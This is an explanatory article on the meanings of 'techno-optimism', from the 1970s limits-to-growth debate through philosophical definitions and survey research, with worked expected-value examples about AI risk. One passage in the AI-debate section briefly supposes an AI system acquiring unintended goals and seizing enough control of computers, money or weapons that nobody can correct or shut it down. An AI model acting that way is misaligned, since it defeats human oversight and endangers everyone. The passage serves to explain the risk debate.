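# Techno-optimism: what the label means and how it is used in debates over AI risk and acceleration

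## Where the word comes from and the questions it runs together

Techno-optimism, or technological optimism, is roughly the view that technology makes human life better and will probably continue to, but usage varies a great deal. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, applies the term to people who think that good outweighs bad, or eventually will, and that technology is a large part of the reason. Other writers apply it to anyone who enjoys new devices, or to people who expect machines to bring about something close to paradise. Since October 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the label has also referred to a camp that wants artificial intelligence (AI) built faster. Many people who fear advanced AI also call themselves techno-optimists.

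### The argument over scarcity

The word's first appearances are hard to date. The Conversation's *What is techno-optimism?*, an explainer by two scholars of technology, puts them after the Second World War but gives no example. By the 1970s the idea was central to a public debate over whether the world could support continued growth.

The quarrel began in 1972 with *The Limits to Growth*, a study by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Club of Rome, an international circle of scientists, officials and business people, sponsored it. The team built a computer model of the world economy and ran it forward to 2100. The model produced "overshoot and collapse", in which population and production climb past what the planet can support and then crash. To avoid this, the team wanted growth in both to stop within a few decades. In *Limits to the Growth Debate* (1976), Lincoln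 Gordon, a senior fellow at the research organisation Resources for the Future, thought the study's data wrong and its method faulty, though the study had more than 2.4 million copies in print. He put the futurist Herman Kahn at the other extreme. Kahn's book *The Next 200 Years* projected trends to 2176 and rejected any significant physical limit to growth, a position Gordon called "almost undiluted technological optimism".

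Gordon distrusted both sides because long extrapolations lead to absurd results in either direction. World population growth of 2 percent a year, continued to 2200, gives 344 billion people. Income growth of 3.1 percent a year, continued to 2276, gives everyone on earth more than $9 million a year. Neither will happen, so both growth rates must change. Gordon thought the useful argument was about which kinds of growth to pursue.

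Not every optimist of the period claimed that progress was inevitable. *The Scientific Basis for Technological Optimism* (1975) is a draft filed under the initials JMC, almost certainly those of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. It argues that, with science already known, people could plan a technology that would keep several times the world's population at several times the American standard of living for billions of years. It expressly does not assert that humanity will inevitably adopt the technology, control its numbers or avoid nuclear war, although its author thought all this likely.

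In *The Un-Easy Case for Technological Optimism*, the legal scholars Krier and Gillette (1985) wrote that the optimists had won the debate, but they were unimpressed by how it was won. Neither side could prove its case about the distant future, they argued, so the debate "came down to believing whatever one wished", and most people wish to be optimistic. They called technological optimism both an article of faith and a theory of politics, and they examined that theory at a time of growing doubt about whether democracies could cope with modern problems. Gordon had explained the opposing view the same way, finding "a widespread will to believe in limits to growth". Both explanations concern why people hold a belief and don't show whether it is true.

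Writers still use the term in its environmental sense. Alexander (2014), in *A critique of techno-optimism*, defines technological optimists as people who expect to solve environmental problems mainly through technology while keeping economic growth as the goal. Marcos (2025) finds the same outlook in international environmental law, where electric vehicles and carbon capture are the favoured remedies, and argues that it leads lawmakers to undervalue changes to the economic system. The 1970s dispute over *The Limits to Growth* also continues. Gordon had praised a rebuttal of the book from the University of Sussex as excellent, but MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, blames the Sussex researchers' attack for a lasting pro-innovation bias in how scholars study innovation.

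### The internet and its enthusiasts

In the 1990s the argument moved from food and minerals to computers. Its best-known critical text, *The Californian Ideology* (1995), by the British media theorists Barbrook and Cameron, tried to explain how former hippies and free-market entrepreneurs on the American West Coast had come to share a creed. It attributed this to technological determinism, the belief that technology shapes society whatever people decide. The heirs of the counterculture thought computer networks would inevitably produce an "electronic agora", where everyone could speak without fear of censorship and big business and big government would lose power. The free-marketeers thought the same networks would produce an electronic marketplace, where the state would wither and anyone could become an entrepreneur. These futures contradict each other, but the two groups did not have to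 choose between them because they expected technology to bring about the future by itself.

Barbrook and Cameron replied that governments had paid for much of the technology that was supposedly making governments obsolete, from a British grant of £17,470 towards Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator, to the subsidies behind the modern computer and the internet. According to the account published with *The Internet Revolution*, a later book edition of their essay, Silicon Valley's boosters dismissed them as "looney lefties". The phrase "Californian Ideology" still caught on. In *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023) write that it has been a buzzword in criticism of the technology industry for almost thirty years.

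The same year, the journalist Virginia Postrel (1995) declared herself a techno-optimist in *Technology = Freedom?* and then spent the rest of the article attacking techno-optimists. Within two pages, the word refers both to people who value what technology has done and to people who think politics no longer matters. Postrel agreed that technology had been a powerful liberating force but rejected the idea that it could end oppression alone. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass had said in 1853 that slavery had an enemy in every bar of railroad iron. Postrel answered that slavery was profitable for slaveowners, could have gone on, and ended through a war that people fought partly out of moral conviction. Her contemporary example was a proposal to make every American worker register in a federal database, which was practical only because computers had become cheap. The database would have extended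 the central power that others expected computers to dissolve.

Three years later a group of writers tried to solve the problem with a new word. Bennahum (1998) and eleven other signers circulated *Technorealism*, a statement of eight principles that claimed the "fertile middle ground between techno-utopianism and neo-Luddism". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The signers held that technologies are not neutral, that government has a proper role online, and that wiring the schools will not save them. They compared themselves to food critics, who can love one restaurant and loathe the next. The Los Angeles Times' *Treatise of the Plugged In Is Disconnected From Ordinary People* reported that the signers refused to call their text a manifesto. An editor at *Wired* complained of its "major 'duh' factor", and Steven Johnson, one of the signers, replied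 that this was the point, since people needed a name for common sense. The Times columnist had signed too, but noticed that the word "inequality" was nowhere in the statement. *Technorealist*, an entry in World Wide Words, a dictionary of new coinages, recorded that the early reception was mostly uncomprehending or negative.

### Taste, optimism and utopia

Techno-optimism gets confused with technophilia, which means liking new technology and readily adopting it, whatever one expects it to do to society. Someone can own every new phone and still believe that phones are ruining childhood, while an economist who credits machinery with most of human progress may dislike switching to new devices herself.

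Technological utopianism goes much further than techno-optimism. It holds that advances in science and technology could and should bring about an ideal society. In one common version, technical growth ends scarcity, and the end of scarcity removes every major social evil. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) gave utopianism a socialist form, in which industrial development delivers a just society almost painlessly. The internet enthusiasts of the 1990s often gave it a libertarian one. An optimist can accept much of the first claim, about scarcity, and reject the second, because richer societies may still have cruelty, loneliness and war. Utopianism requires optimism about what technology can achieve, but not the reverse. Most of the people in the 1970s quarrel were arguing about the narrower question of whether there would be enough to eat.

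### Whether the benefits come automatically

Definitions of techno-optimism differ most in how much they require the optimist to believe. Oxford University Press' *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, a summary of a textbook chapter, gives a version that an optimist could accept. In this version, the optimist believes that humans are much better off today than ever before, all things considered, largely because of technological innovation, and that new innovations can solve many of today's problems. The optimist also admits that some technologies have done harm. The textbook places a "critical" approach between optimism and pessimism. This approach judges each technology separately, and the textbook illustrates it with a restaurant critic, much as the technorealists did.

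The MIT Sloan business school's page *What is techno-optimism?* defines the word as a belief that new technology "will automatically lead to better outcomes for society", especially for workers. The definition, including the key word "automatically", repeats nearly word for word what the economist Daron Acemoglu told Kaushik Viswanath in a 2023 interview, *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*. Acemoglu was describing the idea to reject it. He and Simon Johnson had just published *Power and Progress*, a history of who gains from new technology.

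They criticize what they call the productivity bandwagon, the expectation that better technology eventually improves everyone's wages, opportunities and health. In the simple economic story, better machines make each worker produce more, so employers want more workers and bid up their pay. Acemoglu objects that this depends on what the machines do. Employers have a reason to pay more when a machine gives workers new or more valuable tasks, because those workers then add more to production, but not when it replaces them. Bargaining power also matters, since an employer who gains from a machine may not share the gain with people who cannot demand it.

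Britain's Industrial Revolution is their main evidence. New technology came in from the 1720s, yet in the 1840s children as young as six were still pushing coal carts underground with their heads. Much of the new machinery replaced workers, Britain prosecuted trade unions, and most people could not vote. Conditions improved in the second half of the century, but Johnson says this happened "as a result of a lot of effort". The decades after the Second World War went better because American factories created new technical jobs as they automated, unions bargained for training instead of resisting the machines, and antitrust law limited the largest companies.

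Acemoglu and Johnson still write that "we are greatly better off than our ancestors", as MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023) reports, and that scientific and technological progress is a vital part of the reason. They would pass much of the textbook's test for optimism but reject MIT Sloan's version outright. Reason's *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, a review of their book in a libertarian magazine, mocks the book's apparent ambivalence about the word processor, which put typists out of work, and accuses it of assuming that ordinary people want whatever progressive intellectuals want for them. That objection is about who should steer technology and how well they would do it. It does not dispute the narrower historical point that gains for workers came late and that people had to fight for them. But the history cannot show that the next fight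 will fail, so an optimist can still expect people to win it.

Few people who like technology's record would say that its benefits arrive whatever anyone does, so a definition that includes "automatically" makes the label an accusation of naivety. Other recent definitions also make it a criticism. Peter Lee (2026), in *Techno-Optimism in Innovation Law and Policy*, uses the word for an "asymmetrically positive view of innovation" that plays down its harms, and calls on policymakers to move to "techno-realism", a term almost identical to the one coined in 1998. The Conversation equates techno-optimism with techno-solutionism, in the critical sense of believing that technology can solve every problem. The historian Margaret O'Mara (2019), in *The Church of Techno-Optimism*, ties it to the Silicon Valley political view that technologists are building the future and everyone else, including government,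 "needs to catch up". The textbook's definition describes an opinion about history and about what inventions can do, which people can hold without admitting to the bias Lee describes.

### The vocabulary of the AI debate

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who worry about this risk from AI are mostly thinking of future systems that outperform humans at nearly everything, including planning, research and persuasion. In one scenario, training leaves a system with goals its developers did not intend, and it gains enough control over computers, money or weapons that nobody can correct it or switch it off. In another, a small group of people uses such systems to seize power permanently. Unemployment and misinformation are separate worries because they are serious but recoverable. The older dispute over scarcity also involves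 existential risk. The forum post *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material* describes the collapse of growth and "Unfriendly AI" as competing candidates for the worst existential risk, with people who worry about one suspicious of claims about the other.

An accelerationist is someone who wants AI developed faster and with few restrictions. The most visible group is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that treats speeding up technological progress, especially in AI, as a moral duty. A doomer is someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe. The name is mostly hostile, and opponents use it more than the people it describes. Commentators often treat the two words as opposites, though "accelerationist" describes the policy a person wants and "doomer" describes what a person expects to happen. "Techno-optimist" is also easily used as the opposite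 of "doomer". In Viswanath's interview, for example, Acemoglu complains of two loud and unhelpful camps, the techno-optimists who say everybody will benefit and the people worried about killer robots and existential risk.

### Six questions under one label

A person who calls someone a techno-optimist may be attributing an answer to any of these:

1. Do you like using new technology?
2. Has technology done more good than harm so far?
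3. Will it do more good than harm in future?
4. Will advanced AI do more good than harm?
5. Will the benefits come without deliberate steering?
6. Should AI development go faster or slower?

Much of the confusion comes from mistaking an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Postrel, Acemoglu and Johnson all think technology has done a great deal of good, and all deny that it can be left to itself. Postrel accepted the label because she was thinking of technology's historical record, while Acemoglu and Johnson use it for their opponents because they were thinking of how technology is steered.

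Edith, an invented hospital pharmacist, buys new gadgets the week they come out. She credits vaccines, sewers and fertiliser with most of what makes her life longer and easier than her great-grandmother's, and she expects the next hundred years of inventions to do more good than harm. She would answer yes to the first three questions, but those answers don't determine her views on AI. She might expect advanced AI to follow the same pattern, trust competition to spread the gains, and want it sooner because patients will die if it is delayed.

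She might equally think that AI is an exception to this pattern. People learned to make boilers and aeroplanes safe by studying the ones that failed, but nobody could study a failure that killed everyone or left machines permanently in charge. She can then expect advanced AI to do more harm than good if companies stay on their present course. She can still be hopeful about technology in general, provided she also expects governments to hold back the dangerous systems until engineers know how to control them. Her hope then depends on steering, and she wants AI development to slow down.

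Edith's expectations about AI also don't determine how fast she wants it developed. She could expect wonderful things from it and still prefer to go slowly, because she thinks most of the benefits can wait and some mistakes can't be undone. Or she could dread it and still want her own country to hurry, because she trusts its rivals even less.

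## Two philosophical definitions: Danaher and Königs

Someone who is grateful for vaccines and sewers may still dread advanced AI. Whether that person is a techno-optimist depends on what a techno-optimist has to believe, a question philosophers wrote very little about before 2022. That year Danaher published a long analysis of the concept, and Peter Königs, a philosopher in Germany, answered it with a much shorter one. Both think optimism about technology is hard to justify, but they disagree about whether an optimist must believe that the world is (or will be) good overall, or only that technology makes it better. This disagreement affects who counts as an optimist about a technology that will probably do a great deal of good but might kill everyone.

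### The preponderance account

Danaher offers what philosophers call an ameliorative analysis of techno-optimism, an account of the concept people ought to use given what they want it for. He wants a view definite enough to defend or attack, and people use the word too loosely for a report of its ordinary meaning to provide one. A critic could therefore refute him by showing that his definition serves its purpose badly, but not merely by pointing out that ordinary speakers mean something else.

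Danaher starts with pessimism, which philosophers have analysed more often than optimism. He takes from Paul Prescott the idea that pessimism is a stance, a collection of beliefs and attitudes that a person keeps up over time, much like a policy. Prescott's pessimist holds that the bad prevails over the good. Danaher's preponderance account reverses this, so that an optimist holds that the good prevails over the bad, or will. A techno-optimist also holds that technology plays a key role in bringing this about.

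People with very different outlooks fit the definition. One optimist can think that humans are wicked and expect machines to save them from themselves. Another can be cautious, believing that life is good now and the main task is to keep it that way. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, are often gloomy about the present because people still age and die, but hopeful about the future.

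Danaher's definition requires the good to prevail over the bad because he thinks improvement alone is not enough for optimism. He asks the reader to imagine a world in which life is mostly bad, and a future in which everything stays the same except that everyone gets an extra ice cream each week. That future is better, but hardly a reason for optimism. Someone who defines optimism as the belief that things are getting better could require the improvement to be substantial, but would then have to say how large it must be, such as ten or a hundred times better. Danaher thinks any such figure is arbitrary, and that the most plausible place to draw the line is where the good overtakes the bad.

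He admits that nobody knows how to measure whether the world has crossed that line, and replies that every definition of optimism has a similar problem. This reply is too quick, because it is often easier to judge whether something has improved than to add up all the good and evil in the world. A mother whose child survives malaria because of a drug doesn't need that total to know that the drug made things better.

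Danaher then grades techno-optimism by how far the good prevails, how certain this is, and how much of it is due to technology.

| Form | How far the good prevails | How certain this is | Technology's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain or necessary | Necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More probable than not | Important |
| Weak | By a marginal distance | Possible | Important, but not decisive or sufficient |

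The rows are illustrations, and people can combine answers from different rows. Someone who thinks a wonderful future is merely possible, for example, gives a strong answer in one column and a weak answer in the next.

### The argument an optimist has to make

A definition tells an optimist what she believes and leaves open whether she is right to believe it. To defend the belief, according to Danaher, she needs an argument with four main premises. He takes three of them from a 1966 article on optimism by the philosopher Margaret Boden and adds one about technology:

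- **Facts:** what the world is probably like, or probably will be like.
- **Values:** the standards for deciding whether the good prevails.
- **Evaluation:** judged by those standards, the facts show that the good probably does or will prevail.
- **Technology:** technology probably plays a key role in making this so.

Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) is Danaher's main example. Its facts are trends over the past 250 to 300 years in areas including life expectancy, child deaths, infectious disease, poverty and democracy. The values that make these trends good include health, wealth and equal rights. Pinker's evaluation seems to be that the good now prevails over the bad by a long way. He sees reason, science and humanism as the deeper causes, but new farming methods and medicines directly reduced hunger and disease, so the technology premise holds too.

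The evaluation is the weak point. Pinker's charts show that life has become much better, but the preponderance account requires that it be good on balance, and life could improve greatly from a terrible starting point without becoming good. Most readers will think that a long, healthy and fairly free life is good, and won't notice that this judgment comes from their own view of life rather than from the charts.

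### Five objections and Danaher's replies

Danaher considers five objections to techno-optimism. One, the values critique, is that people disagree about what makes life good. An optimist may celebrate higher incomes and more consumer choice, while a critic may answer that a simple life is better. Critics of transhumanism add that pursuing one value can damage others, because very long lives might be boring and treatments that only some people can afford might divide society in two. Danaher recommends what he calls "pluralistic overwhelm", which means showing gains on so many values that almost any critic will find her own among them. This works less well against a critic who thinks one value, such as the survival of wild nature, outweighs all the others combined.

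The treadmill critique, which Danaher takes from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, also accepts the optimist's values but holds that people get used to whatever they have. Psychologists have found that people often return to their usual level of happiness after a change for the better, and Agar thinks that whole societies may do the same. Danaher replies that this applies mostly to how satisfied people feel. Someone who lives to 150 is better off than someone who dies at 70, even if she is no more cheerful from day to day. Some optimists also hope that technology can raise people's usual level of happiness.

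The unsustainability critique continues the 1970s debate over limits to growth. Optimists reply that technology needs less and less material for the same result. The first aluminium drinks cans, in the 1950s, weighed 85 grams, and by 2011 a can weighed 12.75 grams. Environmental critics answer that total use matters, and a company that made seven times as many of the lighter cans would use more aluminium. Danaher doesn't take a side on resource use, but he points out that optimists need not want endless growth, since technology could also help an economy run well without growing. They could also argue that growth depends more on new ideas than on any particular material, or look for resources on other planets.

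A more extreme version of this critique is that physics suggests the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. Danaher can reply only that current theories might be incomplete and that some future technology might offer a way out. He also notes that a person who accepts this fate could still be a temporary techno-optimist and enjoy the time before the end.

Danaher accepts the insufficiency critique, which holds that machines alone cannot make the future good because people have to invent them and can use them for harm. He thinks a society needs ways to produce ideas, select the good ones, and turn them into things that work. Today markets select ideas that make money, elections select those that please a majority, scientists select those that survive testing, and regulators select those that fit the rules. None of these methods selects specifically for ideas that leave the world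 better off. Danaher concludes that an optimist needs both good institutions and tools, since good institutions would not be enough on their own either. Leonardo sketched a helicopter, for example, but it never flew.

Danaher takes the irrationality critique most seriously. According to this critique, confidence about technology's distant effects looks like faith, because nobody can predict technology far ahead. Michael Keary, one of the critics he discusses, found that people who model the effects of climate change often assume smooth technical progress, although past progress came in bursts and sometimes by luck. The philosopher Alexander Wilson goes further and compares optimists to people who believe the future will reach back and reward them for their hope. Danaher calls the critique "in a sense, unassailable", but he points out that it counts equally against confident pessimism. He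 adds that if life is good on balance now, an optimist can aim to keep it that way without relying on unknown inventions.

Whether optimists or pessimists have to answer the charge of irrationality also depends on the setting. Danaher observes that industry and government are full of techno-optimists, while academics regard them with suspicion. The management scholar Johanna Ahola-Launonen has since studied this. In Aalto University's summary of her work, *What counts as rational in debates about technology is political*, she says that institutions often accept optimism as the rational position before anyone has shown that it is. She sorts optimists and pessimists into twelve types, some drawing on Enlightenment ideas of science and progress and others on Romantic ideas of salvation or authenticity. By her account, people who insist they are only following the science can sound as if they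 are waiting for a technological messiah. Her types are compatible with Danaher's definition because they describe how people reason about technology, while his definition describes what they conclude.

### The modest version

These objections defeat the strong form of techno-optimism. Nobody can predict future technology well enough to be certain that the good will prevail, and technology cannot be sufficient because machines need good institutions. Danaher therefore defends a modest form. He argues that it is rational to think it at least possible that technology will help the good to prevail. Whether it does depends partly on whether people work together to choose good goals and build the institutions to reach them. Believing that they can do this makes them more likely to try, and so more likely to succeed. Danaher concludes that people should cultivate this belief and act on it.

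This is almost the reverse of MIT Sloan's definition, in which automatic benefits are central. Danaher thinks the only kind of optimism worth defending requires people to act rather than wait for the benefits.

Danaher's evidence that belief helps comes from psychology. He cites studies in which people with HIV or breast cancer tended to do better if they believed they could influence their situation, perhaps because they were less stressed and took better care of themselves. Other studies found something similar among people who idealised their romantic partners. But these studies concern individuals, who mostly control their own habits. Danaher has no comparable evidence about humanity as a whole, where one person's hope may not affect anyone else's behaviour.

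Even if the effect is real, it justifies only the belief that success is possible and worth working for. Suppose that a society has a 30 percent chance of managing a dangerous technology well, and that believing in success raises the chance to 40 percent because it makes people try. The belief is worth having, but success is still less likely than failure, so it would be a mistake to conclude that things will probably be fine. The argument therefore fits the weak row of the table better than the moderate one.

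Hope also helps with some problems more than with others. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*, Haggstrom (2024) separates optimism about whether researchers can solve alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, from optimism about whether people can collectively decide not to build an AI that might wipe them out. Pessimism about a collective decision can be self-fulfilling, because companies and governments have less reason to hold back if they expect their rivals to go ahead. Haggstrom thinks this is much less true of pessimism about alignment, because the problem's difficulty doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and pessimistic researchers would still find it fascinating.

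This strengthens Danaher's argument when it is applied to institutions and weakens it when it is applied to engineering. Too much optimism about alignment could even be dangerous, because a developer who thinks the problem is easy may release a system that looked safe in the laboratory but is unsafe outside it. Haggstrom's example of the wrong mix of optimism and pessimism is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 report by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner was optimistic about alignment but extremely pessimistic about China holding back unless a far stronger United States forced it to, so he wanted the United States to race ahead. Someone who held Danaher's modest view would instead have reason to put her hope in an agreement to hold back.

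### Königs's refined improvement account

Königs finds most of this useful but rejects the definition it is based on. Suppose a woman firmly believes that technology will make the world much better. Königs would call her a techno-optimist even if she thinks the world will still contain more bad than good, because there is so much suffering in it, or if she has never considered the question. Under the preponderance account, nobody can classify her until she has considered it.

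The problem is worse for single technologies. Someone who is optimistic about CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, expects it to do people more good than harm, but she need not think it will help good outweigh evil in the universe. Königs considers keeping the preponderance account for technology as a whole and using another for single technologies, but finds that ad hoc.

These examples appeal to ordinary usage, which Danaher did not commit to following, so Königs also appeals to people's reasons for asking whether optimism about technology is justified. They mostly want to know whether to encourage technology, regulate it or stop it, and for that they need to know whether it will make things better or worse than they are now. For example, a regulator has as much reason to approve a good vaccine in a miserable country as in a happy one.

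He doesn't simply return to the improvement view, because it ignores risk. People seldom know what a technology will do, and the most they can manage is to list possible outcomes with rough probabilities. Under his refined improvement account, an optimist is someone who thinks that this whole distribution of outcomes and probabilities is favourable. Königs explains the idea with three scenarios:

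- A technology is certain to do more good than harm. The distribution is favourable.
- A technology has a high probability of doing a lot of good and a small probability of doing negligible harm. The distribution is favourable.
- A technology has about an 80 percent chance of doing more good than harm and about a 20 percent chance of causing human extinction. The distribution is unfavourable.

Someone who accepts the figures in the last scenario is a pessimist about that technology, even though she expects it to turn out well. Königs thinks that if she said we can be optimistic about AI because it has only a 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation, people would take it for a cynical joke.

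Königs's account also has an awkward case. If technology's only effect were to give everyone a weekly ice cream, people should prefer having it to not having it, so anyone who expected this would count as an optimist. Danaher designed the ice-cream example to block that result. Königs could reply that this person is a very mild optimist, and that this is all anyone needs to know to decide whether to allow the technology. Calling the person an optimist is less satisfying as a description of their outlook on the future.

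### Danaher's later defence

Danaher does not seem to have answered Königs directly. The closest thing to an answer concerns Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a transhumanist philosopher who calls himself a "positive pessimist". Sorgner thinks technology has reduced poverty and lengthened lives, but also that life is mostly striving and suffering, with short moments of pleasure. He is a real example of the person Königs had in mind, who thinks technology helps a great deal and the world is bad.

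*In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism* (Danaher 2023) argues that it is not techno-optimism to believe that life is endless suffering to which technology adds only a few pleasant moments. Danaher asks "Better relative to what?" in response to the claim that technology makes things better.

But the ordinary answer to that question is that things are better than they would be without the technology. Danaher's stronger argument is that Sorgner is wrong about how good life is. Surveys find that most people are satisfied with their lives, and Danaher thinks people are usually better judges of this than philosophers are. He may well be right, but he and Sorgner could disagree about this while agreeing about every effect technology has ever had, and then only one of them would be a techno-optimist under the preponderance account. Sorgner replied to Danaher and four other critics of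 his book in *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture*.

The two definitions suit different questions. Danaher asked whether people should embrace transhumanism as a worldview, and few will join a movement that promises only to make a bad existence slightly better. Königs asked whether society should welcome new technology, which is also the question in most debates about AI.

### A worked example

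Suppose someone thinks advanced AI has an 85 percent chance of producing a gain of 100 and a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of L. Both values measure, in arbitrary units, how much better or worse the world would be than it is now.

The preponderance account also requires a number for how good the world already is. If that number is −40, the bad currently outweighs the good. A gain of 100 would raise it to +60, and the good would then prevail. This has an 85 percent chance of happening, which is "more probable than not", and AI would be the reason, so the person may count as a moderate optimist. The size of the catastrophic loss, L, doesn't affect this result, because the good still prevails with a probability of 85 percent whether L is 200 or 200,000. If the world started at −300, the gain would only raise it to −200, and the same person with the same opinion of AI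 would not be an optimist.

The table grades optimism by how likely the good is to prevail and by how far, but not by how bad things get if it doesn't. Danaher might object that he wrote his definition for technology as a whole, but it would work the same way there if the probabilities were the same.

For Königs the person is an optimist if the distribution is favourable. One natural reading of "favourable" is that the expected value is positive, where the expected value is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

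0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × L > 0, so L < 85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 567.

The person is then an optimist only if the catastrophe is less than about 5.7 times as bad as the gain is good. With Königs's figures of 80 and 20 percent, the limit is 4 times, and with a 1 percent risk it is 99 times. If the gain is a richer world with less disease, and the catastrophe is the death of everyone alive and the loss of all later generations, most people would consider the catastrophe far more than 5.7 times as bad as the gain is good. A person who thinks AI is the only way to avoid extinction from another cause would value the gain much more, and might reach the opposite answer from the same probabilities.

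Königs does not commit to expected value. He admits that "favourable" is vague and suggests that a distribution is favourable when people should prefer the arrival of the technology to the status quo, but he leaves open how to decide that. If L is 300, the expected value is positive (85 − 45 = 40), but someone who thinks it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives could still prefer the status quo. Königs expects many real cases to be hard in this way even when the probabilities are clear. He asks, without answering, how small the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI would have to be before people should welcome it.

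Comparing a technology with the status quo also leaves out the question of when to build it, which governments and companies often face. Suppose L is 400. Building AI now has an expected value of 85 − 60 = 25, so it is better than never building it. If ten more years of safety research would cut the risk to 5 percent, building it later would be worth 95 − 20 = 75. Waiting is then better unless the delay itself reduces the expected value by more than 50. An optimist in Königs's sense can therefore want AI development to slow down.

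Königs himself is fairly optimistic about AI. In a talk at a conference on the philosophy of AI (abstract in PT-AI's *Presentations C Abstracts*), he argued that academics who write about AI ethics exaggerate AI's problems. In *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics*, Königs (2025) attributes this to pressure to publish. These academics comment on new technologies and have to publish to keep their jobs. Journals have little interest in an article saying that a new AI application is excellent, but they find one saying that it is deeply worrying quite acceptable.

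If he is right, readers should lower the probabilities of harm they take from this literature. He doesn't say by how much, and the main example in his talk is social media, where he thinks the evidence shows that fears about filter bubbles and misinformation are exaggerated. That has little bearing on whether the chance of extinction is 15 percent or 1 percent. People who sell AI also have incentives, in their case to emphasise good news.

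### From technology as a whole to one technology

Danaher thinks techno-optimism is most interesting as a view about everything that technology produces. Such a view implies little about any single invention. Someone can think technology as a whole has been good for humanity and still agree with Danaher that it is a stretch to call the nuclear bomb good all things considered, even allowing for the argument that fear of it has prevented wars between great powers.

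If nine technologies are each worth 20 and a tenth is worth −50, the total is favourable at 130, but it would be 180 without the tenth. Optimism about the whole would be a reason to accept the tenth only if people had to take all ten or none. Some technologies are partly bundled. Danaher notes, for example, that AI runs on digital technology, which runs on electricity. But his modest optimism assumes that people can select among ideas, which must sometimes mean rejecting one.

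Technology's record is still some evidence. If Edith knew only that an invention was new, the good that earlier inventions have done would give her a reason to expect good from it. This evidence is weaker the less the invention resembles earlier ones. The record also can't be used to judge the risk of extinction, because people can only read it if no invention has killed everyone.

The record is also a poor guide to particular promises. In *The Techno-Realist Manifesto*, Agar and Whatley (2024) quote the Harvard ageing researcher David Sinclair as saying that "it's actually going to be easy to cure aging and cancer". They think such remarks reflect a general belief that progress will make people healthier, wealthier and wiser, and they warn against relying entirely on future breakthroughs. Past success in medicine makes it reasonable to expect more, but it doesn't show that a cure for ageing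 will be easy.

An inference in the other direction, from AI to technology as a whole, can be much stronger. Suppose that Edith values nine technologies at 20 each, as before, and that the tenth is advanced AI, with an 85 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 15 percent chance of losing 5,000. The expected value of AI is 85 − 750 = −665, and the total for all ten is −485. If she judges by expected value, she can't accept those odds for AI and be optimistic about the future of technology as a whole. If she expects governments and engineers to cut the risk to 1 percent before anyone builds advanced AI, its expected value is 99 − 50 = 49 and the total rises to 229.

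## Enjoying technology without expecting utopia: what surveys measure

Danaher and Königs both define a techno-optimist by what she expects of technology, not by whether she enjoys using it. Marketing researchers have measured both in the same people since 1999. Their results support only part of the common complaint that the public's tastes contradict its expectations, with the same people queuing for new phones and speaking gloomily about what technology is doing to the world. If the complaint is right, the number of people who buy or use a technology is a poor guide to the number who are optimistic about it.

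### The Technology Readiness Index

Their questionnaire comes from *Technology Readiness Index (Tri)*, published in 2000 by the marketing scholar Parasuraman to measure how ready people are to take up new technology at home and at work. The original version had 36 statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements soon became dated. In 1999, 58 percent of Americans agreed that it was unsafe to do financial business online, but by 2009 only 38 percent did. *An Updated and Streamlined Technology Readiness Index*, by Parasuraman and Colby, therefore tested 45 old and new statements on 878 American adults in 2012 and kept 16, four for each of four scales.

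| Scale | What it measures | Sample statement | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Belief that technology gives people more control, flexibility and efficiency | "New technologies contribute to a better quality of life" | 3.75 |
| Innovativeness | Tendency to try technology early and to lead other people's opinions of it | "Other people come to me for advice on new technologies" | 3.02 |
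| Discomfort | Feeling overwhelmed by technology and not in control of it | "technology systems are not designed for use by ordinary people" | 3.09 |
| Insecurity | Distrust of technology and worry about the harm it may do | "People are too dependent on technology to do things for them" | 3.58 |

The average respondent agreed that technology improves life but was neutral about being among the first to try it. The average respondent also agreed that technology makes people dependent and distracted. These answers are compatible, because someone can be glad to have a map on her phone and still think that people look at their phones too much.

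People who are keen on new products tend to think well of technology, with many exceptions. Optimism and innovativeness had a correlation of .54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly. In 1999 it was .52. If scores on both scales followed a bell curve, a correlation of .54 would mean that about 32 percent of the people in the top half for optimism were in the bottom half for innovativeness. Short questionnaires measure any trait imperfectly, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Correcting for this raises the correlation to about .65 and lowers the 32 percent to about 27.

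Parasuraman and Colby also sorted the respondents into five groups with similar answers. The "hesitators", 13 percent of the sample, were optimists but not technophiles, scoring 4.06 for optimism and only 1.91 for innovativeness. The "pioneers", another 16 percent, scored about 4 on all four scales. They try new technology early and think it improves life, but they also think it makes people dependent and damages relationships. None of the five groups combined high innovativeness with low optimism, so people who love gadgets but think technology makes life worse seem to be rare.

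The hesitators are the least reliably identified of these groups. When Parasuraman and Colby sorted people again using the original 36 statements, the hesitators' optimism fell to 3.35, and only 37 percent of the people in the new hesitator group had been hesitators under the short version. The high correlation is better evidence than the exact size of any group.

Blut and Wang (2019), in *Technology readiness*, doubt that optimism and innovativeness need separate scales. They combined 193 samples totalling 69,263 people and found that a model with one negative trait and one positive trait, which merged optimism and innovativeness, fitted the data better than a four-trait model. But they were trying to explain why people use technology, and two different traits can affect that in much the same way.

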